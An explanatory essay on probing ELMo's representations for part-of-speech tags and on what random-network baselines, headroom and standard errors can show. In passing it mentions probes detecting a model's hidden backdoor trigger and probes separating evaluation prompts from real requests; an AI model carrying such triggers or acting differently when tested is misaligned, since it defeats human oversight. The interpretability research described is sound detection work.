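# Probing ELMo against random-projection baselines: what small accuracy differences can and cannot show

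## Probes, ELMo and part-of-speech tagging

A probe, sometimes called a diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a neural network's internal vectors. The network itself was trained to do something else, such as predict the next word, without labels for that property. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the vectors, they must contain some information about parts of speech. Probing was popular in language research between 2016 and 2019. Many of these studies probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, and many used part-of-speech tagging, the task of assigning each word in a sentence its grammatical category.

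A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline. One common baseline is the same classifier's score on vectors from an untrained network.

### How a probe works

The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so nothing the probe learns can flow back into it.
2. Run sentences through the model and save one vector per word from the layer of interest. Write $h_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th word.
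3. Train a classifier to predict the label $y_i$ from $h_i$, on sentences that already carry correct labels.
4. Score the classifier on held-out sentences, meaning sentences it did not train on. Its accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly.

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives only the vector of the word it labels, not the neighbouring vectors. If context helps the probe choose the right tag, the model must already have encoded that contextual information in the word's vector.

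Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared layers of ELMo with two kinds of probe. The simpler is the linear probe:

$$\hat{y}_i \sim \text{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per label. A label's score is the dot product of its row with $h_i$, plus that label's entry in $b$. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, with label $k$ receiving $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The probe's prediction is the most probable label.

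The other probe, MLP-1, is a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer:

$$\hat{y}_i \sim \text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h_i))$$

Here $g$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The formula leaves out the constant shifts, as Hewitt and Liang do. $g$ lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum captures; without it, the two matrices could be multiplied into one and the probe would be linear. This probe is also much larger than the linear one. For vectors of 1,024 numbers and 45 labels, $A$ has about 46,000 entries, while $W_1$ and $W_2$ together have just over a million at Hewitt and Liang's default of 1,000 hidden units.

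The extra capacity changes the kinds of mistakes a probe makes as well as the number. Hewitt and Liang inspected errors by hand and found that MLP-1 often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this error far less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that MLP-1 combines separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" to make the distinction itself. If so, part of a large probe's output comes from the probe rather than the model.

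They report accuracy on the development data and also used the loss on that data to decide when to stop training, so the figures may be slightly too high. This is unlikely to matter much for comparisons between layers, since every layer went through the same procedure.

### ELMo

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models. ELMo uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state, whereas today's large language models use transformers.

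Layer 0 turns the spelling of a word into a vector. It applies 2,048 filters to short character sequences, passes the result through two further layers and compresses it to 512 numbers. It uses only the word's characters, so a word has the same layer 0 vector wherever it occurs. It can also produce a vector for a word that never appeared in training.

Layers 1 and 2 bring in context. Each consists of two LSTMs, one running left to right and the other right to left, and each LSTM outputs 512 numbers per word. Joining the two outputs gives a vector of 1,024 numbers. Layer 1 takes the layer 0 vectors as input, and layer 2 takes the output of layer 1. A residual connection also adds layer 1's output to layer 2's.

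ELMo learns by predicting words in both directions. For a sentence of words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, training maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1}, \dots, t_N) \Big)$$

The first term measures how well the forward model predicts each word from the words before it, and the second measures how well the backward model predicts it from the words after it. At position $k$, the model therefore uses the forward half of the top layer to predict word $k+1$ and the backward half to predict word $k-1$. The joined vector depends on the whole sentence, including word $k$, but the objective does not directly reward encoding word $k$'s part of speech, or even enough information to recover word $k$. Any information about parts of speech in layers 1 and 2 either came from the words' spelling or arose because it helps to predict neighbouring words.

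Peters and colleagues trained the original version on about 30 million sentences. Hewitt and Liang used a release trained on 5.5 billion words.

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same group, tested the character-based layer (layer 0) of several such models on word analogies. In a four-layer relative of ELMo, this layer solved 74.2% of the grammatical analogies (bird is to birds as goat is to goats) but only 11.5% of those about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway). GloVe, an earlier set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word, scored 77.9% and 79.2%. The character layer therefore mostly captures the form of words, which helps a lot with tagging because endings such as -ed, -ly and -s are strong clues to grammatical category.

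The contextual layers let ELMo represent two occurrences of the same word differently. GloVe's nearest neighbours for "play" include "played", "player" and "game", which mix verbs and nouns. Peters and colleagues took ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about baseball and found that the nearest match was another sentence about a baseball play. A Broadway "play" likewise matched another theatrical one. They interpreted this as evidence that ELMo distinguishes both part of speech and sense. But "play" is a noun in both examples, so on their own they are better evidence about senses than about tags.

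### Tagging the Penn Treebank

The standard dataset for English tagging is the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words that Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*. A program tagged the text and human annotators corrected it. Probing studies mostly use its *Wall Street Journal* articles. Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences and used a set of 45 tags. The 1993 paper lists 48, of which 12 are for punctuation and currency symbols. The tags are finer than the word classes of school grammar. For example, NN marks a singular noun, NNS a plural noun, VB the base form of a verb, and VBZ the third person singular present.

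A sentence from Schneider's lecture slides *Parts of Speech* (2016) shows why tagging is difficult: "My cat who lives dangerously no longer has nine lives." The first "lives" is a verb (VBZ), and the second is a plural noun (NNS). Linguists call the vocabulary item "lives" a word type and its two occurrences word tokens. Each token gets its own tag. The designers of the Treebank emphasized this and marked a word's function in its sentence wherever they could. For example, "both" has a different tag in each of "both the boys", "the boys both", "both of the boys" and "both boys and girls".

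A probe on layer 0 cannot tag both tokens of "lives" correctly, because they need different tags but have the same vector. A probe on layer 1 or layer 2 might get both right, because the vectors there can differ depending on whether the preceding word is "who" or "nine".

Peters and colleagues probed ELMo with linear part-of-speech classifiers, which tagged 97.3% of test tokens correctly from layer 1 and 96.8% from layer 2. Taggers built specifically for the task reached between 97.3% and 97.8% at the time. Because a linear classifier adds so little capacity, Peters and colleagues considered the result a direct test of ELMo's representations. This interpretation assumes that a high score must be due at least partly to what the contextual layers learned.

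### What the word alone gives away

Most tokens are much easier to tag than "lives". Many word types only ever have one tag, and punctuation marks, which count as tokens, are nearly all trivial to tag. Even among ambiguous types, one tag usually dominates. The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* cites "flour", which can be a verb ("flour the pan") but is almost always a noun. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (2021) cites "a", which can be the name of a letter but is nearly always a determiner.

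This suggests a tagger that ignores context altogether. Count how often each word type $v$ carries each tag $y$ in the training data, call the count $n(v, y)$, and always answer with the commonest tag:

$$\text{tag}(v) = \arg\max_{y}\; n(v, y)$$

The word-identity baseline is the accuracy of this lookup table on held-out text. Types that never occurred in training need a fallback rule, such as tagging them all as nouns. No tagger that uses only the word type can beat the table on the training data, because the table already gives each type its most frequent tag there. On new text, a tagger that uses spelling has the one advantage that it can make a sensible guess about an unfamiliar word ending in -ly.

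Charniak and colleagues showed in 1993 that such a tagger is right about 90% of the time, a level that *Part-of-Speech Tagging* calls surprisingly high. Later work has used it as a baseline, and Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing any classifier with a baseline at least this good. A probe can label about nine tokens in ten correctly even if the model has learned nothing about grammar, provided the vectors let the probe identify each word, because it can learn the tags that go with those words from its own training data.

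### Three meanings of "encodes"

Papers often summarise a good probing result by saying that a layer "encodes" part of speech. This can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that ELMo's vectors encode part-of-speech tags can mean that some function, however complicated, could compute the tags from the vectors. This is a weak claim, because if the vectors preserve the whole sentence, anything that can be worked out from the sentence can also be worked out from the vectors. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera. Someone can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera learned to recognise objects.

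The claim that a representation encodes a property can mean that a simple probe, such as a linear function, can extract the property after training on a reasonable amount of data. Such a claim always depends on the family of probes and on how they were trained. According to the blog post, a probing experiment can test whether the representation has features that predict the property, can be picked up by a given family of functions after a given kind of training on a given dataset, generalize to held-out examples, and do better than a baseline representation. Only the last condition separates what the model learned from what its input already contained.

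Finally, it can mean that the model *uses* the information. For ELMo's layer 2 that would mean that its predictions of neighbouring words depend on some trace of part of speech in the vectors. To find out, researchers have to intervene. In one such method, amnesic probing, they take the direction $w$ that a probe has found for a yes-or-no property and remove it from each vector,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

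and then check whether the model's own output gets worse. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, provided that the operation did not damage anything else. If it does not, the question stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A probe's accuracy helps show whether a vector contains some information, such as a word's part of speech, and whether a simple probe can read it. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because a vector can contain information that no later computation depends on. High accuracy on new text is good evidence that the information is present, but low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too weak to extract it.

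Specialists now see probes this way too. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the field's most widely used tools but class their results as correlational. They accept probing as a way to establish that information is present, to compare layers, and to generate hypotheses that an intervention can then test. They reject it as evidence that a model uses a property, and do not regard probing alone as an account of a model's mechanism. For some purposes, knowing that information is present is enough. In one of their examples, a model had a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and simple linear probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. Such a probe can be useful as an alarm even if it doesn't explain how the behaviour comes about.

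Hewitt and Liang trained the same part-of-speech probes on ELMo's layer 2 and on Proj0, an untrained bidirectional LSTM that takes ELMo's layer 0 vectors as input. The two gave nearly the same tagging accuracy. This is puzzling because, taken at face value, it would mean that training on billions of words added almost no information about parts of speech to layer 2 beyond what random weights pass along from layer 0.

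## What a random-projection baseline is and why it tags so well

Proj0 is a random-projection baseline. Researchers build one by filling some or all of a network with random numbers instead of trained weights and freezing it. They then probe its vectors exactly as they would probe the trained model's. Because the random part has learned nothing about language, a high probe score must come from the trained parts, from the way the architecture passes its input along, or from what the probe learned from its own labelled examples.

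Researchers have built random-projection baselines in several ways, and readers can easily misread a result if they don't know which parts of the network kept their trained weights.

### What stays trained

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used the simplest version, a single random matrix. They took trained word vectors $e_i$ of 300 numbers each, multiplied every one by the same random matrix $W$, and pooled the results into one vector for the whole sentence:

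$$h = f_{\text{pool}}(W e_1, \dots, W e_n)$$

The random projection matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows, and its entries are random numbers between $-1/\sqrt{300}$ and $1/\sqrt{300}$. The pooling function might take the largest value in each dimension across the sentence's words. Only the word vectors are trained, so comparing this baseline with a trained sentence encoder shows what the encoder adds to good word vectors.

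The random matrix expands the word vectors to the same size as a trained encoder's output, so the comparison is fair on size. On a task that sorts questions by type, a classifier reached 81.5% accuracy from the pooled 300-number vectors, 88.8% from the random expansion and 90.8% from InferSent, a trained encoder that also outputs 4,096 numbers. The random expansion improved accuracy by 7.3 points over the pooled vectors, compared with 9.3 points for InferSent.

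A random matrix contributes much less to tagging. A linear probe on $We$ computes $a^\top (We) = (W^\top a)^\top e$, which is still a linear function of the original vector $e$. The matrix also adds no context, so the two tokens of "lives" from the earlier example still share one vector.

Proj0 adds context by running one untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained layer 0 vectors from left to right and another from right to left. The probe takes their outputs as input. The two tokens of "lives" now have different vectors because their neighbours differ. Comparing ELMo's layer 1 or layer 2 with Proj0 therefore shows what training the recurrent layers contributed beyond good word vectors and access to the neighbouring words.

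Those word vectors already contain much of the information needed for tagging. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a projection that reduced layer 0 to six numbers per word, and an MLP probe using only those numbers still tagged 92% of tokens correctly.

Tenney and colleagues built a baseline closely related to Proj0 in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). They kept ELMo's layer 0 and replaced the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. Multiplying by an orthonormal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so it loses no information. This baseline tests almost the same thing as Proj0, but within ELMo's architecture.

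Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. In their untrained network, every word type has an arbitrary vector unrelated to its spelling or meaning, so "nine" is no closer to "ten" than to "cat". Comparing a trained network with this one shows how much training contributed in total, including its effect on the word vectors.

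*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) builds both versions for two transformers. One version has random layers on top of trained embeddings (the context-free vectors at the bottom of a transformer, which correspond to ELMo's layer 0), and the other is random throughout. The difference between them shows how much the trained embeddings contribute to accuracy when everything above them is random.

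A random probe direction is a different kind of control, despite the similar name. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the vectors of six trained language models for a direction that separates test questions from ordinary user requests. They computed the direction from 16 pairs of prompts and scored new prompts by their dot product with it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. When they used random directions instead, AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

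This control keeps the network fully trained, so it can't measure what training contributed. It shows only that an arbitrary direction would not have done as well. The evidence for this is that the results clustered tightly around 0.5, which Heidari and colleagues also report. An average of 0.5 would not be enough, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so random directions average 0.5 on any data.

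### Why random weights preserve so much

It may seem that random weights should scramble a sentence beyond recovery. To see why they mostly don't, it helps to look at how an LSTM updates its state. At word $t$ it computes

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the LSTM's memory, $h_t$ is its output, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. The vector $g_t$ is the new material, which depends mostly on the current word. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much old memory the LSTM keeps, how much new material it adds and how much it outputs. Training adjusts the gates so that the LSTM keeps what helps with the task and drops the rest.

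Random gates have no such preferences. Zhang and Bowman drew all the weights of their untrained network uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero. A rough calculation for word vectors of 500 numbers shows that with weights this small, almost every gate in the first layer lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Treating them all as one half gives

$$c_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} g_t + \tfrac{1}{4} g_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8} g_{t-2} + \dots$$

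The memory is a weighted sum of the words so far, in which each word contributes half as much as the word after it. The LSTM that runs from right to left does the same for the words that follow.

A probe can separate these contributions because random vectors with several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 500 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is usually below 0.1 in absolute value. Each word therefore adds a recognisable pattern to the sum. The strength of the pattern helps indicate the word's distance, and left and right neighbours appear in different halves of the joined vector. The same principle applies to Proj0, although the details differ because ELMo's layer 0 vectors are not random and may be larger.

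Training only the output layer on top of a fixed random network is an old technique. Zhang and Bowman point out that reservoir computing works this way. Researchers have used reservoir computing for speech recognition and time series prediction. A probe on an untrained LSTM has the same design, so its ability to learn a task is not surprising.

What does the probe learn? The word-identity baseline stores one tag per word type, so it must get one of the two tokens of "lives" wrong. If the neighbours are readable too, a probe can learn something closer to a table from word configurations to tags:

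$$\text{tag}(u, v, w) = \arg\max_{y}\; n(u, v, w, y)$$

Here $v$ is the word to tag, $u$ and $w$ are its neighbours, and $n$ is the number of times that sequence occurred in the training data with tag $y$ on the middle word. For example, "lives" is a verb in "who lives" but a plural noun in "nine lives". Zhang and Bowman hypothesised that probes on untrained networks succeed in roughly this way, by memorising word configurations and their tags.

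Such a table needs a lot of labelled text. Zhang and Bowman's networks had a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which allows 2.5 billion pairs of adjacent words, most of which never occur in any given corpus. A probe can reduce the problem by learning separate weights for the word and for each neighbour. But in a fully random network, what it learns about "nine lives" doesn't help with "ten lives" unless it has also seen "ten" in a similar role. If the hypothesis is right, the untrained network should do well with many labels and badly with few.

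### Taking the labels away

Zhang and Bowman tested this while comparing training tasks. They trained LSTMs on language modelling, English–German translation, skip-thought (predicting the next sentence) and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence), using up to 63 million sentences, or 5 million for translation. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on 100%, 10% and 1% (a few hundred) of the labelled sentences in the Penn Treebank training data.

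They probed for supertags as well as part-of-speech tags. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it. For example, the supertag of a transitive verb specifies one noun phrase to its left and another to its right. There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags, and choosing the right supertag depends much more on context.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for layer 1 of the untrained network (the better of two random initialisations) and for the best layer of the best bidirectional language model.

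| Task | Labelled data | Word-identity baseline | Untrained network | Best language model | Lead from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

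When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network beat the word-identity baseline by 3.9 points on part-of-speech tagging and 13.8 points on supertagging. Since the network's word vectors were random, this improvement can only come from the neighbouring words. The random weights carried information about those neighbours into each word's representation, and the probe learned from the labels how to use it.

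With 1% of the labels, the untrained network fell 7.3 points below the word-identity baseline on part of speech, while the language model lost only about 2 points. Zhang and Bowman's random word vectors alone reached 79.5%, 5 points higher than the untrained LSTM layer above them. So with few labels, using random weights to mix in neighbouring words hurt tagging, presumably because the neighbours obscured the word itself and the probe had too few examples to learn how to use them.

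The word vectors show the same pattern. With all the labels, trained and random word vectors gave almost the same tagging accuracy (90.6% and 90.2%), and both were close to the word-identity baseline. With 1% of the labels, the trained vectors reached 89.7% and the random ones 79.5%. The trained vectors also beat the word-identity baseline by almost 8 points in that condition, although Zhang and Bowman describe the baseline as an upper bound for word vectors. This is probably because many test words never occurred in the small training set. The baseline has no information about those words, whereas trained vectors place them near training words that are used similarly.

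Zhang and Bowman also tested directly whether neighbouring words can be recovered, by training a probe to name the word a fixed number of positions away from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained networks beat every trained network on this task, although the language models beat them on tagging. Training evidently made the networks worse at preserving exactly which words stood nearby and better at representing what those words imply about grammar.

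The first layer gave better results than the second for immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. The fading sum may explain why this effect was especially strong in the untrained networks. A second random LSTM mixes the words again, and by the same rough calculation, stacking two left-to-right layers gives the previous word about as much weight as the current one. This would also explain why tagging accuracy in one of the untrained networks dropped from 93.8% in layer 1 to 90.3% in layer 2. A random baseline's score depends on its depth, which matters when comparing it with a particular layer of a trained model.

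Zhang and Bowman conclude that their trained networks represent syntactic features and don't just let the probe recover word identity, and their results support this well. The evidence about what probes do with the *untrained* network is less direct. It shows that the probe can recover neighbouring words and needs many labels, but this would be true whether the probe memorises particular word sequences or learns general rules, such as "a word after 'the' is rarely a verb". In both cases, the probe learns which tag to choose from the labels and not from the network.

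### Random transformers

The LSTM results don't carry over neatly to transformers. Acs and colleagues probed multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa, two transformers that each cover about 100 languages. They used 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting a noun's case or a verb's tense. Each task had 2,000 training examples, and no target word appeared in both the training and test data.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

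| Version of the model | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Random throughout | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| No model, always the most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

These gaps are far larger than those Zhang and Bowman found with full data. The random transformers also used almost no context. When Acs and colleagues masked the words next to the target or shuffled the whole sentence, the random models' accuracy changed by less than one point.

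There are at least two plausible reasons. One is that these probes had fewer labels than Zhang and Bowman's did in the condition where random context did harm, since even 1% of the Penn Treebank sentences contain several thousand labelled words. The other is that a transformer layer combines words by attention, a weighted average over the whole sentence. With small random weights, the average is nearly even, so an adjacent word counts about as much as a distant one.

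Acs and colleagues take the result as support for Zhang and Bowman's claim that probes on random networks rely on the identity of words. But the probe can't have succeeded by memorising whole target words, because the test words never appeared in its training data. It more likely relied on parts of words. These models split rare words into pieces, 3.1 per target word on average for mBERT, and in 98% of the tasks the probe used the last piece. In many languages that piece is an ending that marks case, number or tense. Even if the vector for an ending is random, it is the same each time, so the probe can learn which tag goes with it.

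Because random models rely on such low-level patterns, Acs and colleagues decided not to use them as baselines. This seems too strict. A baseline that measures how accurate a probe can be using low-level patterns alone is useful, as long as readers know that this is what it measures.

The same paper contains a better reason for caution. Probes on mBERT's trained embeddings alone reached about 80%, compared with 73.5% when random layers were added on top. The random layers apparently damaged information that the embeddings already held. mBERT's trained layers therefore lead the random ones by 16.9 points but improve on their own input by only about 10. The other 7 points or so reflect damage that the random layers do and the trained layers avoid. Comparing trained layers with their input, as well as with random layers, gives a better measure of what they add.

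### What a win and a tie show

If a trained network and a random one have the same architecture, input and probe, they differ only in the weights that one of them learned. A clearly higher score for the trained network is then due to training those weights, unless the random network was an unlucky draw. That risk seems minor, since Zhang and Bowman's two random initialisations differed by 0.1 points on part of speech with full data, and Wieting and Kiela's results mostly varied by less than a point across five random seeds.

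Beating a baseline shows only the benefit of training the parts that the baseline leaves random. Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained layer 0 and randomizes the layers above it, so if ELMo's layer 2 beats Proj0, the gain comes from training above layer 0. ELMo could beat a fully random network because of its trained word vectors alone.

A tie doesn't show that training added nothing. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one when labels were plentiful, but the gap was 20 points when labels were scarce. With plentiful labels, the probe could learn from them what the untrained network lacked.

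A tie can also reflect an undemanding task. Wieting and Kiela compared their random encoders with InferSent and with SkipThought, an encoder that took around a month to train. Over ten standard sentence tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average, and SkipThought was 0.4 points behind it. (SkipThought was at a disadvantage, since it used older word vectors.)

Results varied more on tasks designed to isolate single properties. One task was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. The random matrix scored 97.1%, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought. Another was to detect whether someone had swapped two adjacent words. The random matrix scored 49.8%, no better than guessing (50%), because pooling discards word order. A random recurrent network reached 62.9%, ahead of InferSent at 57.3% but behind SkipThought at 69.4%. The same trained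 encoder can lose to a random one, tie with it or beat it, depending on what the task requires. Wieting and Kiela suspect that the standard tasks don't reflect what the trained encoders do better.

The machine learning researchers Rahimi and Recht describe two reactions to random features working, neither of which is a claim about the trained network. In a good mood, one marvels at the power of random features, and in a sombre mood, one concludes "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it."

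Probes can tag words less accurately from a trained network than from a random one, even when the trained network has learned its own task almost perfectly. One of Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders reproduced its input with nearly no errors, yet probes on its second layer tagged 70.2% of words correctly, about 20 points below probes on the same layer of an untrained network. The autoencoder had learned to store sentences, but in a form that didn't help a probe that reads one word's vector at a time.

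A recent example from chemistry shows how much it can matter whether this comparison is run. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a network trained to build drug-like molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients. They probed its vectors for molecular properties such as size, polarity and the presence of halogens. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, they took high scores as a sign that the vectors were "chemically grounded and not random".

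The revised version of August 2026 added an untrained network with the same architecture. A S and colleagues ran it on the same 32,054 molecules and trained the same linear probes. On every property, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's, on scales where 1 is perfect. For drug-likeness, the property that SynFlowNet's training rewarded, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size.

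The two networks tie because each of these properties follows directly from the structure of the molecule, which both networks receive as input, and random weights preserve enough of that structure for a linear probe to recover the property. Memorisation doesn't explain the tie, because when A S and colleagues trained the probes on random labels, the probes scored at chance on held-out molecules.

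A S and colleagues conclude that the high scores reflect the architecture and the input format, and they withdraw the claim that the probes show learned chemistry. Training did accomplish something, since the trained network generates synthesisable, drug-like molecules and the untrained one cannot, but they conclude that this family of probes doesn't detect it. They acknowledge that they used only one random initialisation and one split of the molecules into training and test sets, but a difference of 0.005 is unlikely to become important with another random draw.

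Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the full set of labelled sentences, and with that much data Zhang and Bowman's untrained network was only about 3 points behind. Proj0 also has an advantage over that network because it starts from ELMo's trained layer 0, which lets a probe use the spelling of words that weren't in its training data. A near-tie in tagging accuracy between Proj0 and ELMo's layer 2 is therefore roughly what one should expect, even if layer 2 learned a great deal about grammar during training.

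## How much room tagging accuracy leaves for a difference

A one-percentage-point gap in tagging accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how large the gap could have been. Suppose word identity alone is enough to tag about 90% of tokens correctly, and annotation errors keep even an excellent tagger below about 98%. Any representation that preserves word identity will then score between about 90% and 98%, whatever else it contains. The lower figure is the floor, the accuracy that simple inputs allow. The upper figure is the ceiling, the most that the full input allows. The difference between them, about eight points here, is the headroom.

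### Where the floor and the ceiling lie

With the full labelled data, Zhang and Bowman measured a word-identity baseline of 89.9%. This number depends on their choice to treat every word outside a vocabulary of 50,000 as the same unknown word, which meant the baseline could not use the spelling of rare words.

ELMo's layer 0 does use spelling and gives a higher floor. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports that a probe with two hidden layers, trained on layer 0, tagged 93.7% of the Penn Treebank's test tokens correctly. The same kind of probe reached 97.5% on layer 1 and 97.3% on layer 2. Proj0 takes layer 0 vectors as input, so its floor is closer to 94% than to 90%, and ELMo's trained layers exceed that floor by less than four points.

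Tagging accuracy has a ceiling below 100% because the Treebank's own tags contain errors and inconsistencies. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning reported that the best taggers got about 97.3% of tokens and 56% of whole sentences right. After examining some of the remaining errors, he concluded that better machine learning or better features would not help much more. According to a lecture slide from UT Austin, he attributed 58% of the errors to tokens whose correct tag is unclear or whose annotation is inconsistent or wrong, and thought a tagger could plausibly correct another 16% of the errors.

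In one example on the slide, "They set up absurd situations, detached from reality", "set" could be past or present tense. In another, "discontinued operations", "discontinued" could be an adjective or a participle. If annotators tagged such words differently in similar sentences, a probe could not match every tag, even with complete grammatical information.

At 97.3% accuracy, a tagger makes 2.7 errors per hundred tokens, and 58% of 2.7 is about 1.6. A tagger that fixed all the other errors would therefore score about 98.4%. This ceiling is a rough estimate because the slide's percentages add up to slightly more than 100, and because a tagger can sometimes reproduce the annotators' mistakes after learning from data that contains them.

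### The untrained network's share of the headroom

Zhang and Bowman's best language model reached 97.0% accuracy, 7.1 points above the word-identity baseline. Their untrained network, with random weights and a well-trained probe, reached 93.8%. That is 3.9 points above the baseline, or 55% of the best model's gain.

The exact share depends on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Headroom | Untrained network's share | Best language model's share |
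|---|---|---|---|
| 97.0%, the best accuracy observed | 7.1 points | 55% | 100% |
| 98.4%, estimated from Manning's error analysis | 8.5 points | 46% | 84% |
| 100% | 10.1 points | 39% | 70% |

Both shares shrink as the assumed ceiling rises, but their ratio stays the same. This makes the comparison between the two networks more reliable than either share alone.

Tasks can also rank differently by share of headroom than by raw gap. On supertagging, the untrained network trailed the best language model by 7.7 points, more than twice its deficit on part of speech. But the headroom was also much larger, because the word-identity baseline scored only 71.6%. The untrained network covered 13.8 of the 21.5 points between that baseline and the best model, or 64%, a larger share than it covered on part of speech.

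The choice of layer matters even more. The untrained network's weaker second layer reaches 90.3% or 90.5%, depending on the random initialisation, which covers only 6% to 8% of the same 7.1 points. An accuracy of about 90% therefore means that the probe got almost nothing from this layer beyond the identity of the word.

### Differences that could be due to chance

The differences between ELMo's own layers are smaller still. Voita and Titov cite accuracies from Hewitt and Liang's tuned probes of 97.3% for layer 1 and 97.0% for layer 2. Hewitt and Liang's development set has 40,117 tokens, so a difference of 0.3 points is about 120 tokens, and 0.1 points is about 40.

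A standard error estimates how much an accuracy would vary from one sample of text to another. Suppose a probe tags each token correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its accuracy on $n$ tokens then has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{40{,}117}} \approx 0.00085,$$

or 0.085 percentage points. For the difference between two accuracies measured on separate samples, the variances add, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$:

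$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} \approx \sqrt{2} \times 0.085 \approx 0.12 \text{ points.}$$

A difference of 0.3 points is 2.5 standard errors and would rarely arise by chance, but one of 0.1 points is less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

This calculation makes two assumptions that don't hold. One is that tokens are independent. *Wall Street Journal* articles repeat names and phrases, and a probe that mistags "Systems" in a company's name will probably do so again when the name recurs. Ten such errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A standard correction for groups of $m$ tokens whose errors have correlation $r$ multiplies the variance by

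$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

For example, articles of 500 tokens with a correlation of only 0.005 would multiply the variance of the difference by about 3.5, raising its standard error from 0.12 to about 0.22 points. A gap of 0.3 points would then no longer be convincing.

Manning's sentence accuracy of 56% suggests that errors don't cluster much within sentences. Sentences in the development set average about 24 tokens, and if errors were independent, 97.3% tagging accuracy would leave about 52% of sentences of that length without a mistake. The actual figure is only slightly higher, and variation in sentence length would explain part of the difference. Errors are more likely to cluster across an article, because the same words recur in it.

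The other assumption is that the two probes tag separate samples. In fact they tag the same tokens and tend to fail on the same ones, such as those with a wrong tag in the Treebank. A paired test ignores these shared failures and counts only the tokens on which one probe is right and the other wrong. Let $b$ be the number of tokens that only the first probe gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

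$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_d \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

At 97% accuracy, each probe makes about 1,200 errors. If the probes shared no errors, $b+c$ would be about 2,400 and the standard error about 49 tokens, or 0.12 points, as before. If they shared three quarters of their errors, $b+c$ would be about 600 and the standard error about 24 tokens, or 0.06 points. A lead of 120 tokens would then be about five standard errors, while a lead of 40 tokens would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is still inconclusive.

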